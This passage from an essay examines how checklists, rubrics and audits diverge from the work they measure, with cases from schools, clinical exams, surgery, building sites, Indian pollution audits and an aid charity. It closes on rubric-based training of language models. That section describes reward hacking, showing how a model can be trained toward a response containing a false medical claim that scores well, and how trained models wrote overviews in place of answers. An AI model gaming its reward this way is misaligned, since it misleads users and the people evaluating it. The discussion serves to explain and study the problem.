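Balan and Jönsson came closer to an independent test. They worked with 153 pupils in eight classes at four Swedish schools for a school year. The pupils studied the same four topics, each for about three weeks. All received feedback based on the teachers' criteria, but pupils at one school never saw the criteria. The other schools added examples of work, then rubrics, and one school eventually used both together. Before and after the year, pupils took tests made up of old national test questions, and one person marked all of them. Teachers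 did not see the results, so they could not teach to the test.

Scores rose at every school, but the size of the rise was unrelated to how explicit the criteria were. The school that never showed its pupils the criteria went from 58.2 to 81.4, and the school that ended with both rubrics and examples went from 70.7 to 87.1. The researchers adjusted scores for the difficulty of the questions, so these are not ordinary percentages. Balan and Jönsson suspect that the feedback, which was new to the pupils, produced most of the gain and hid any smaller effect of the criteria.

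The researchers also looked for criteria compliance with a questionnaire on pupils' goals. If explicit criteria make pupils care about marks at the expense of learning, "performance goals" should rise with explicitness. They rose significantly at one school with an intermediate level of explicitness, but not at the school with the highest level. The scale is a rough measure of criteria compliance because it mainly measures whether pupils want to do better than others and impress the teacher. A pupil who wants neither can still do only the minimum that a rubric requires.

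The study had no control group and no random assignment, though it is often described as an experiment. Teachers chose how explicit to make their criteria, and only one teacher, at one school, used each level of explicitness. The school with the most explicit criteria also had the most educated parents. The results are therefore consistent with explicit criteria having a small benefit, a small harm or no effect.

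A better test would compare students with and without a rubric on new tasks, some time later, and have experts who had not seen the rubric judge the work as a whole. The results would support Torrance's worry if the rubric group did better on the listed criteria but worse in the experts' judgement, and would make it look much less serious if the group did better on both. Panadero and colleagues ask for studies of long-term effects and of transfer to other subjects, which suggests that few exist.

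Teachers can choose criteria that are harder to meet superficially. Campbell and Bokhove borrow two examples from Susan Brookhart, a specialist in classroom assessment. "Has three sources" becomes "Uses a variety of relevant, credible sources", and "Write five paragraphs" becomes "Write a compelling thesis". The original criteria are presence-based, so anybody can verify them by counting. The replacements are closer to the substance, but each is in effect a small global rating inside the rubric, and two markers may disagree about what is compelling.

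### Checklists and global ratings in clinical examinations

Medical schools have compared the two kinds of judgement more directly. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move between timed stations and carry out a task at each, often an interview with an actor playing a patient. An examiner traditionally ticks off a list of things the candidate should ask or do. The list was meant to make marking objective, so that a candidate's result would not depend on whether the examiner liked them.

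Regehr and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales*, tested both methods on surgical trainees performing technical tasks. Expert examiners' global ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores and distinguished better between trainees at different stages of training. Completing a checklist first did not improve an examiner's global ratings. These results depend on the examiners' expert knowledge of good surgery, so they do not show that a layperson's overall impression would be better than a checklist.

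*OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) examined how scores vary with clinical experience. Fourteen medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors each interviewed two simulated patients for 15 minutes. An examiner rated every interview with a checklist and a global scale. The practising doctors did significantly better than the other two groups on the global scale and significantly worse on the checklist.

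Experienced doctors can score lower than students on clinical checklists, probably because they don't collect information the way the list assumes. A student who can't yet tell which facts matter is right to ask about everything. An experienced doctor recognises a familiar pattern early, asks the few questions that would confirm it or rule out something dangerous, and stops. Suppose a checklist for a patient with chest pain has 20 items. A student who works through 16 of them scores 80%. A doctor who suspects a clot in the lung after the second answer might ask only nine and score 45%, because the decisive question earns the same point as a routine one about family history, and the doctor loses points for skipping questions that weren't needed.

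This interpretation has a weakness. Hodges and colleagues also asked for a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and the three groups, including the practising doctors, did not differ significantly in accuracy. Examiners can also see a candidate's age and ease of manner, and may have given higher global ratings to people who looked like experienced doctors. With only 14 people in each group and two patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy, but it does not prove that the global rating was right and the checklist wrong.

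*A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-based Assessment* (Ilgen and colleagues, 2015) found that examiners using checklists agreed well with one another, and that checklists distinguished between trainees better than earlier work had suggested. Global scales, however, were more consistent across stations and seemed better at capturing the finer points of expertise, and a single scale could be used for many tasks.

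The choice should also depend on how serious an omission is. An expert who skips a question about family history has probably saved a minute, but forgetting to ask about allergies before prescribing penicillin is a dangerous mistake, and an examiner may overlook it if the candidate seems confident. Such an item belongs on a checklist however experienced the candidate is, preferably as a condition for passing.

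### Method write-ups in school science

From the late 1990s, GCSE science courses, which pupils in England and Wales take until the age of 16, awarded marks for investigations, including the pupil's write-up, under four headings: planning, obtaining evidence, analysing it and evaluating it. A high mark for planning required the pupil to use scientific knowledge, identify the factors to control and, where appropriate, justify a prediction. For evaluation, pupils had to comment on the quality of their evidence, identify any anomalous results and suggest improvements to the procedure.

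The scheme rewarded all of these things because scientists do them. But the marker relied mostly on the write-up. A pupil who writes the prediction after seeing the results, or suggests "more repeats" because that earned a mark last time, produces much the same text as a pupil who thought the experiment through. Teachers also had an incentive to choose investigations that reliably gave pupils something to write under each heading, such as the resistance of a wire, over questions whose answers neither they nor their pupils knew.

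Keiler and Woolnough (2002), in *Practical Work in School Science*, studied pupils doing GCSE science coursework and found that they did much of it with marks in mind. In the same year, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that the coursework assessment had little educational value and had made practical work tedious for pupils and teachers. The committee had heard witnesses but had not measured learning. Even so, the problem was probably real, since teachers, pupils and politicians all complained about it.

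The gap between compliance and substance also appears in lessons that don't count towards a grade, so marking schemes cannot fully explain it. For *Does Practical Work Really Work?*, Abrahams and Millar (2008) observed 25 typical practical lessons in English secondary schools, most of them ungraded, and interviewed teachers and pupils. The lessons were generally effective in getting pupils to do what the teacher intended with the equipment, but much less effective in getting them to use scientific ideas to guide what they did or to think about their data. Pupils often followed the instructions like a recipe, and teachers put most of their effort into making sure that everybody got the expected result.

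An honest write-up of such a lesson would be entirely accurate, because the pupils did heat the copper sulphate and see it turn white. But they learned little of the science, which makes this a case of means-ends decoupling. Abrahams and Millar found the problem by asking pupils what they thought they were doing.

England later stopped giving GCSE marks for science coursework. In courses taught from 2016, pupils carry out required practicals, the school signs a statement that they had the opportunity to do so, and at least 15% of the marks in the written exams test knowledge of practical work. Pupils no longer gain marks by embellishing their write-ups. But they can learn the answers to questions about a standard practical from a revision guide or video, and the school is an interested party reporting on its own procedure.

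### Essays written for a marking program

The automated essay markers of the 2000s and early 2010s often failed to detect that an essay made no sense, which a human marker can notice even when following a rubric too literally. These programs measured features such as an essay's length, the rarity of its words, its grammatical errors and its apparent organisation, then weighted them to best reproduce the scores of human markers. These features go together with good writing when students are trying to write well, but they are not what makes it good, so somebody who knew about them could produce them without writing well.

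In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that automated marking programs can give high marks to meaningless essays. He used the BABEL Generator, a program he built with students, which takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical but meaningless sentences full of long words. One essay on privacy opened with the claim that "privateness" would never be "lauded, precarious, and decent". A commercial marking product gave it 5.4 out of 6. BABEL essays also got top marks from e-rater, the Educational Testing Service's marking program, on a practice site for the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school.

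Perelman had shown that an essay could get a high score from these programs without meaning anything. He had not shown that gibberish could get a candidate into graduate school, because a person also read every essay in the real GRE, and candidates don't have a generator in the exam room. His result matters even if nobody cheats, because teachers who learn that long words and long paragraphs raise scores may begin to teach students to write them.

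ETS researchers responded in 2018 with a detector for BABEL essays, which addressed that generator but not the general weakness. *Calling Out Bluff* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested newer automated markers based on neural networks, which learn their own features from examples, and found that researchers could replace or pad up to a quarter of an essay with irrelevant material without lowering its score. Irrelevant additions raised scores on average.

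Current language models would have little difficulty recognising a BABEL essay as nonsense. A fluent, well-organised essay that makes no new point or relies on an invented fact is harder to detect. It can satisfy a rubric on structure and use of evidence, and it will pass a model's check for an example in each paragraph. Students can also use a language model to write such an essay.

Automated marking is now used in high-stakes tests. Texas began using an automated engine for most written answers in its state school tests in the 2023–24 school year, with people rescoring about a quarter of them. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, said in 2024 that AI should not be the sole marker of a student's work. In 2025, Massachusetts corrected the scores of about 1,400 state test essays after an AI marking error. Teachers in Lowell had noticed that some marks did not fit what the children had written.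 The program had undervalued real work, which is the reverse of Perelman's problem, but the teachers found the error by reading the essays, as readers of a BABEL essay would have.

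## Audit records compared with observed practice

The teachers in Lowell found the marking error by reading the essays, but auditors rarely examine the work so directly. An auditor who visits a hospital for a week cannot watch a year's operations, so the auditor spends most of the visit on records and the hospital's own systems for checking itself. Michael Power, a British accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that this way of auditing changes the organisations that undergo it.

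### Power's hypothesis

Company auditors have long relied on samples and tests of internal controls because nobody can recheck every transaction. Power described how this approach spread as British governments extended audit to hospitals, universities and other public services in the 1980s and 1990s. A hospital could satisfy an auditor by showing a procedure for reviewing its care and a file proving that the reviews took place. To do that, it had to make its work auditable by arranging it to leave a trail an outsider could check.

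Power expected two problems. Staff might produce the audit trail and otherwise carry on as before, which is policy-practice decoupling. Or the audit might "colonise" the organisation, so that staff plan their work around whatever it measures. Colonisation can lead to means-ends decoupling, because staff really do what the audit requires but lose sight of its purpose.

He supported this mostly with examples and the history of policy, so it is best treated as a hypothesis: when auditors inspect records instead of work, organisations put their effort into the records, which become a worse guide to the work. If so, records should look better than what an observer sees. But people also fill in forms carelessly when no auditor will read them, so the gap should also widen when auditors begin to rely on the records, or narrow when they begin to inspect the work. If records under heavy audit matched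 what observers saw, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

### The surgical safety checklist

An observer in an operating theatre can hear whether the team carries out the checks recorded on its form. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its 19-item surgical safety checklist in 2008. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic (Sign In), before the first incision (Time Out) and before the patient leaves the theatre (Sign Out). At Time Out, for example, the team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient and the procedure, and say what problems they anticipate. This conversation takes a minute or two, but a team can tick the boxes in a few seconds without having it.

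Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed 142 operations at an American children's hospital that used its own version of the checklist. The hospital's data showed that staff had completed the pre-incision part in 100% of these operations. The observers saw no team complete all 13 items, and saw an average of 4 completed per operation. The study covered a single hospital, and observers can miss a check that somebody makes quietly or early, but missed checks are unlikely to account for an average gap of nine items. Because the record was the same for every operation, it also could not help identify which patients were at risk.

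This meets the first part of the test for Power's hypothesis but not the second. Levy and colleagues did not measure the gap before anyone began counting completed forms, so ordinary haste could have caused it.

Other observers have found that teams skip some parts of the checklist far more often than others. For *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres* (2013), Pickering, Robertson and colleagues watched 294 operations at five hospitals. Teams attempted Time Out in 87% of them and Sign Out in only 9%. Of the attempted Time Outs, 55% covered all the required information. Staff could truthfully have told a manager that they used the checklist in most of these operations.

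### Three outcome studies that disagree

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor. It compared 3,733 patients who had operations before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had them afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%. The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in time. Teams carried out all six for 34% of patients beforehand and 57% afterwards, an increase that is better evidence of changed practice than a completed form.

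The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes at the hospitals. The staff also knew they were part of a study. Even so, the results were striking enough that many health systems made the checklist compulsory, including the United Kingdom's National Health Service in 2009.

Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists from 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both changes. The hospitals had reported almost complete compliance. In an accompanying editorial, the surgeon Lucian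 Leape suggested that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because staff were not really using it.

Mayer, Sevdalis, Rout and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical checklist implementation project*, studied how patients' outcomes varied with checklist completion at five British hospitals. Teams completed the full checklist in 62% of cases. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of a complication were more than 40% lower in those cases. Partly completed checklists showed no such benefit, and low-risk patients did not seem to benefit even from complete ones.

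By a rough calculation, Leape's explanation requires proper use of the checklist to have spread to no more than about a quarter of operations in Ontario. The margin of error there runs from a 10% fall in the odds of a complication to a 3% rise. If proper use cuts complications by 40%, spreading it to a quarter of operations would cut them by about 10%. Such limited use is easy to believe after the Houston result, in which the records showed perfect compliance but no checklist was completed in full.

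But the 40% may be too high. Teams that finish the checklist may also be better organised or less rushed than teams that don't, and adjusting for the patient's risk doesn't correct for that difference. Ontario's data can't settle the matter, because they contain only the hospitals' reports of use, not observations. Anyone who thinks the checklist works can argue that the hospitals didn't use it, and the only way to test that claim is to watch the operations.

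The best evidence that the checklist can improve patient outcomes comes from Norway. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, randomised the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals began to use it. The complication rate was 19.9% without the checklist and 11.5% with it. Because the trial covered only two hospitals, it is weak evidence of how often a checklist introduced by government order would do as well.

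### Why a checklist works in one hospital and not another

A checklist prevents harm only by getting people to do things they would otherwise have left out. If a hospital already gives antibiotics on time for nearly every operation, a reminder to do so will change little. Patients in Ontario died at about half the rate of patients in the eight hospitals at the start of the WHO study. Many of the Ontario patients were also having minor operations, and Mayer and colleagues found no benefit for such patients.

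The way a hospital introduces the checklist also matters. For *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance* (2013), Hannam, Glass and colleagues watched 100 operations at each of two neighbouring hospitals in New Zealand. One had been a pilot centre for the WHO study, and the other had introduced the checklist independently and fitted it into its existing routine. Sign In took place in 96% of operations at the pilot hospital and 31% at the other, and Time Out in 99% and 48%. Sign Out was less common at both, at 22% and 9%.

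The pilot hospital did much better on these figures, but two or more of the professional teams (surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses) took part in Sign In and Time Out more often at its neighbour. Nurses alone led the checklist at the pilot hospital, while all three professions shared the lead at the neighbour. An observer counting completed checks would find nothing wrong if a nurse read out every item while the surgeon adjusted the lights.

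Hannam and colleagues did not compare patients' outcomes, so their study cannot show which arrangement was safer. A check done in every operation with half the team listening could prevent more harm than a better conversation that happens in a third of operations. Which is safer probably depends on the item being checked. One attentive person can confirm that the patient received antibiotics, but a surgeon's warning about likely blood loss helps only if the anaesthetist hears it.

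The results also explain why a checklist that succeeds in a trial may not succeed elsewhere. Pilot hospitals have researchers counting compliance and usually a few enthusiastic staff, which hospitals lack when the government simply orders them to use the same form and report by a deadline.

### Safety statements on Australian building sites

In Australia, a business must write a safe work method statement before it begins high-risk construction work, such as work at height. The statement sets out the work, its hazards and the measures to control them, according to WorkSafe Victoria's *Safe Work Method Statements (SWMS)*.

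According to WorkSafe Queensland's *Safe work method statements*, once the statement is written, the business has to give a copy to the principal contractor, who runs the site, and then make sure the work follows the statement. It also has to revise the statement when necessary and keep it until the work is finished. The document therefore has readers with different needs. A roofer wants to know where to clip on a harness. A principal contractor wants evidence that a subcontractor has planned the job, and lawyers may go through every line after an accident.

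The responsible business may leave writing the statement to a manager or consultant who won't be on the roof and who may adapt it from the last job. An extra page on hazards makes the statement look more thorough to an auditor but gives the roofer less reason to read it.

In *The role of safe work method statements in the Australian construction industry*, David Borys (2012) compared the statements with work on site and found a gap between work as managers imagine it and work as people perform it. This is unsurprising, since people have to interpret general instructions under the conditions of the day. If a delivery blocks the spot where the lifting platform should stand, the crew can wait, move the platform or use a ladder. Moving the platform may be a sensible departure from the statement and using the ladder may be a dangerous one, so a gap isn't automatically a failure of safety, and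 a count of departures would not distinguish the two. Borys's study was qualitative and did not measure what share of statements matched the work.

Complaints about the paperwork fit Power's hypothesis better than Borys's finding does. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Safe Work Method Statements* (2014) quotes an article by Paul Breslin, a safety specialist in the building industry, who reported criticism that the statements had often become "so large and complex that they are impractical to use". The blog's *Serious questions raised over the role of Safe Work Method Statements* (2013) reports that several delegates at a conference that year blamed the federal safety commissioner's office for the excessive emphasis on the statements. The office sets safety criteria for building firms and audits the firms against them.

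The Office of the Federal Safety Commissioner gives a different account. Its fact sheet *Safe Work Method Statements (SWMS)* (2020) says that the office requires the statements only for high-risk work, does not dictate their form or content, and treats them as one part of a contractor's risk management. It adds that principal contractors can ask for more. The fact sheet dates from seven years after the conference, so the office may have relaxed its approach in between. But both accounts could also be right. Contractors who don't know what an auditor will look for have a good reason to include everything, because an auditor can spot a missing hazard more easily than an unread page, so paperwork can grow even when nobody requires it.

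That mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Builders have an interest in blaming a regulator, and fear of legal action could lead to long documents even without audits. Safe Work Australia, the national safety agency, reported that construction businesses spent much more time per week preparing these statements than businesses in the other industries it surveyed. But construction also has more work that legally requires them, so the difference doesn't show that the time was wasted.

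Accident figures are also weak evidence of what safe work method statements contribute to safety. *Factors that influence the effective use of safe work method statements*, a review of research on workers' knowledge of the documents, points out that deaths in Australian construction have declined. But equipment, training and the kinds of building under construction also change over time. To find out what the statements contribute, researchers would need to compare similar sites that use long statements, short ones and perhaps a conversation before each shift, and record what the crews did.

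### Factories that chose their own auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits, run with the regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment came much closer to a full test because the researchers measured the work, changed the audit and then measured the work again.

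Gujarat's High Court had introduced the audits in 1996, after the regulator's inspections seemed to have failed. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and sent a report in a standard format to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

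The plants chose and paid the auditors. A plant in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for a year's audit, but collecting and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor around 40,000. Some auditors therefore could not have been taking all the samples. Before the experiment began, auditors, plants and regulators all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator mostly reviewed them as a formality. All three kept up the procedure anyway, much as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

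Duflo and colleagues took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were due for this kind of audit, and randomly placed about half of them under a reformed system. The reform had several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the report showed.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the treated plants, half of these back-checks came within ten days of the auditor's visit.
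- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If one visit in five is back-checked and the checks are independent, an auditor who invents the readings for ten visits has only an 11% chance (0.8 to the power of 10) that nobody will repeat any of them. Whether this risk exceeds the detection threshold, above which honest work pays better than a false claim, also depends on the penalty. The reform specified no penalty in its first year, though auditors could reasonably fear losing future work.

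To measure accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant and divided it by the standard deviation of the back-checks, so that they could combine pollutants measured in different units. They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then took the mean of the two averages:

Δ_all = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2

A score of zero means the auditor's readings agreed with the back-checks on average. The formula has a small flaw, because a reading that is too high for one pollutant can cancel one that is too low for another.

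### What the auditors had been reporting

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at plants still under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. These visits show how accurate the reports were under the old system.

Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to keep a plant out of trouble but not so low as to look too good. Only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range.

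The reports were also wrong about clean plants. The back-checks found more very low readings than the audits did, probably because writing down a number just under the limit is cheaper than measuring. A plant that had paid for filters might therefore get the same report as a plant without them.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings for particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
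| Back-check readings for particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The third row is the difference between the share of audit readings within the limit and the share of back-check readings within it. This 28.8-point difference is a net figure, although Duflo and colleagues describe it as the share of false reports of compliance. If auditors also reported some compliant plants as violators, the share of false passes was higher than 28.8%. Some of the disagreement on any one plant will reflect real day-to-day changes in pollution, but random variation of that kind would not so consistently bring the audit readings within the limit.

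The first two rows show that the reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Auditors under the reformed system still reported particle levels just under the limit almost three times as often as back-checks found them.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the reform. They had the same staff and equipment in both cases, so ignorance and incompetence can't explain the old reports. Most of the false claims in the Chinese medical trials were honest mistakes, but the auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution and did so when it was profitable.

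Because the reform came as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the treated plants when the accuracy bonus began, with no matching jump in the others. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. There was also tentative evidence that the back-checks helped. Auditors initially had no reason to expect checks at plants outside the reform, but those who had recently had a reading repeated at such a plant became more accurate at these plants.

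Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can take the higher fee and still invent them. If the fee is too low to pay for the samples, random assignment only changes which auditor skips them. This reasoning is sensible but unconfirmed, because the experiment did not test the parts separately.

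### From truthful reports to cleaner water

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. They tried to visit every plant in the experiment. Audit reports alone would have left out the roughly three in ten plants that filed none in a given year, and the dirtiest plants had the most to gain by not filing. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated plants, mainly because of a fall in water pollution. The difference in air pollution was small and could be due to chance.

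The share of readings within the legal limits was 57.3% in the control group and about 2.7 points higher among the treated plants, a difference that chance could explain. Almost all of the reduction in emissions came from the worst polluters, which often stayed above the limit. Someone judging the reform by the number of plants that passed would have concluded that it did nothing for the environment.

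The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power and water in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, and in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. A truthful report was therefore much more likely to bring a severe penalty for a very dirty plant than for a slightly dirty one, and better audits changed what the factories did only where serious penalties were likely.

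The size of the average fall depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They give good reasons to think the high readings were real, including those plants' records of earlier violations, but the true effect could easily be much smaller or larger than 0.21.

The result only partly supports Power's hypothesis. As the hypothesis predicts, the gap between record and work narrowed when someone returned to the chimney with an instrument. But the old audits were already supposed to measure pollution directly, rather than examine filing systems, and they failed because clients were paying for a favourable answer. More attention to first-hand evidence would not have helped while the factory could hire a different auditor to collect it. In every market for outside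 audits that Duflo and colleagues know of, the audited party hires the auditor, and companies that need an audit of an AI hiring tool generally choose the auditor too.

The experiment is also evidence against a gloomier reading of Power, in which more auditing always means more ritual. Back-checks, which are audits of audits, led to cleaner water here, though a critic of audit might expect them to produce more paperwork. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

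Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its rules in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which funded the study. The new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes both as part of what the experiment tested. If the complementarity argument is right, leaving out the central payment or the accuracy bonus could weaken the reform considerably. The reform could also weaken over time. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people doing the back-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

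### The aid organisation that counted toilets

A record can also mislead an organisation even when everything in it is true. In *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) describe what happened in the Asia office of an international aid organisation, under the pseudonym TDO. The paper develops their earlier *The accidental implementation of an institutional ritual* (2018).

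TDO worked on energy, food, water and poverty in Asia, and had built its reputation on small, inventive projects designed for local conditions. Donors in rich countries were becoming more concerned about how charities managed their money, and its head office in the United Kingdom responded with a new accounting measure, "beneficiary statistics", which counted the people each project reached.

The staff in Asia took the measure seriously and began to choose projects that would raise it. They repeated existing projects to add a few thousand beneficiaries, when they would once have developed something new. They avoided advocacy, such as pressing a government to change a policy, because its beneficiaries are hard to count and its results may take years to appear. A project to improve health became one to build toilets. The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any evidence that people's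 health improved. One manager in the region said, "In the books it's a success story. But for us it's a failure".

This is means-ends decoupling without deceit. The toilets existed, the staff reported them accurately, and a back-check like those used in Gujarat would have confirmed every figure. The staff also knew that something was wrong. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to ask whether anyone was healthier, which the accounts did not record.

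This case resembles that of the teacher who drills basic skills because the bonus depends on them, except that the head office had not meant to set a target. The UK director told the researchers that he had introduced the numbers only to give supporters some idea of the scale of the organisation's work, and he was frustrated that some of his staff thought the count mattered most. Ramoglou and colleagues call this an "institutional accident". In their view, leaders often announce a measure for the sake of outsiders and expect, without saying so, that staff will go on working as before. The staff in Asia did not share the background needed to guess this, so they followed the instruction as it stood.

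Suppose a director writes that the organisation must do well on its beneficiary numbers. The director may believe in the measure, may not care what staff do about it, may doubt it but still want staff to follow it, or may hope that everyone will quietly ignore it. Staff could easily misunderstand, because the wording is the same in each case. A branch that depends on the head office for money takes a large risk if it guesses that the instruction is only for show.

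This account calls for some caution. The director was explaining the failure of a measure he had introduced, so he had a motive to say that he never meant it seriously. "Hardly any evidence" of better health may also reflect how little anyone measured health. Toilets can prevent disease, especially if a whole village uses them, but the benefit may not be visible without a proper survey. The account also covers only one organisation, which Ramoglou and colleagues chose because it illustrates their theory.

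They propose that leaders tell staff openly what a measure is for and how little it can show. That would have spared the office in Asia some pointless projects. It is less satisfactory for donors, who would still receive a number that the head office itself doesn't believe in, and may give to whichever charity reports the largest one. If they do, staff will have to work to raise the number again, however clearly the director has explained it. Donors and staff would have learned more from a survey of illness in the villages before and after a project than they did from the count, though the survey would have cost more and its results would have been disappointing in some years.

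## Training language models against checklists

The aid organisation's staff in Asia chose projects that would raise the beneficiary count because they thought the head office wanted them to. Training a language model on a checklist score produces a similar shift without any misunderstanding, because training changes the model in whatever direction raises the score. The process has no equivalent of m, the shame or self-respect that keeps some people honest when nobody checks. Researchers can save the model's answers and have someone else judge them, so they can measure the record and the substance separately. Few of the studies of journals, schools and hospitals managed to do this.

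### From verdicts to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scoring can be exact, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one or run the code. That doesn't work for a patient's question about medication. Developers therefore write a rubric for each question, or have a language model write it, and use another language model as the verifier. One round of training goes like this:

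1. The model receives a prompt, such as the patient's question, and writes several different responses, often 16.
2. The verifier reads each response and decides whether each item in the rubric holds.
3. A program combines the verdicts into a single score, the reward.
4. The program compares each response's reward with the average for that prompt. It then adjusts the model so that above-average responses become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

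The third step is usually a weighted sum. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

R = (Σ_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + Σ_{w_k<0} |w_k| (1 − g_k)) / Σ_k |w_k|

Here w_k is the weight of item k, and g_k is 1 if the verifier marks the item as true and 0 if not. Items with positive weights describe things the response should do, and items with negative weights describe faults. A response gets a fault's weight as credit if it avoids the fault. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

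Suppose a patient asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Response A is "Ibuprofen can make blood pressure tablets less effective, so ask your pharmacist first." Response B says the same, then recommends paracetamol as a good alternative for the false reason that it lowers blood pressure.

| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can make the tablets less effective | 5 | Holds | Holds |
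| Names an alternative painkiller | 3 | Does not hold | Holds |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 2 | Holds | Holds |
| Makes a false medical claim | −4 | Does not hold | Holds |

Response A scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14, or 0.79, and response B scores (5 + 3 + 2)/14, or 0.71. If these were the only two responses, training would make the model more likely to write something like A.

This can go wrong in two ways. If the verifier misses the false claim, B scores 1.00 and training favours B. A better verifier would fix that. But if the rubric has no item about false claims, A scores 7/10 and B scores 10/10, so training favours B however good the verifier is.

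### What models gain from checklists

Training on checklists can make models better at following instructions. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, using 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. For each request, a large model used answers of varying quality to write a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two responses, and the large model scored them on each item from 0 to 100. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a certain word appears, its result counted too. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained the small model to favour the response with the higher total.

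They also trained the small model on judgments the same large model made without a checklist, and on judgments from Skywork, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answer people would prefer).

| Benchmark | Before training | With checklists | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 75.0 | 77.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
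| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two compare its answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The checklist-trained model improved on all five, while the model trained by the same judge without a checklist got worse on every one, sometimes only slightly. The gains therefore came from the checklists and not just from using a larger model as the judge. But the paper's title is too broad, since the reward model did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. The IFEval gain also depends on lenient scoring, which ignores small formatting slips. Under strict scoring, the score rose only from 72.5 to 72.6.

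Viswanathan and colleagues define a good checklist as one that a response satisfies if and only if the response is acceptable. Their first checklists fell short of this standard, and in early experiments the trained model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They then added an item to every checklist requiring a direct response without irrelevant material. Their method also made this kind of failure less likely than the loop described above does, because they collected all the pairs of responses before training began, so the verifier did not score new responses as the model changed.

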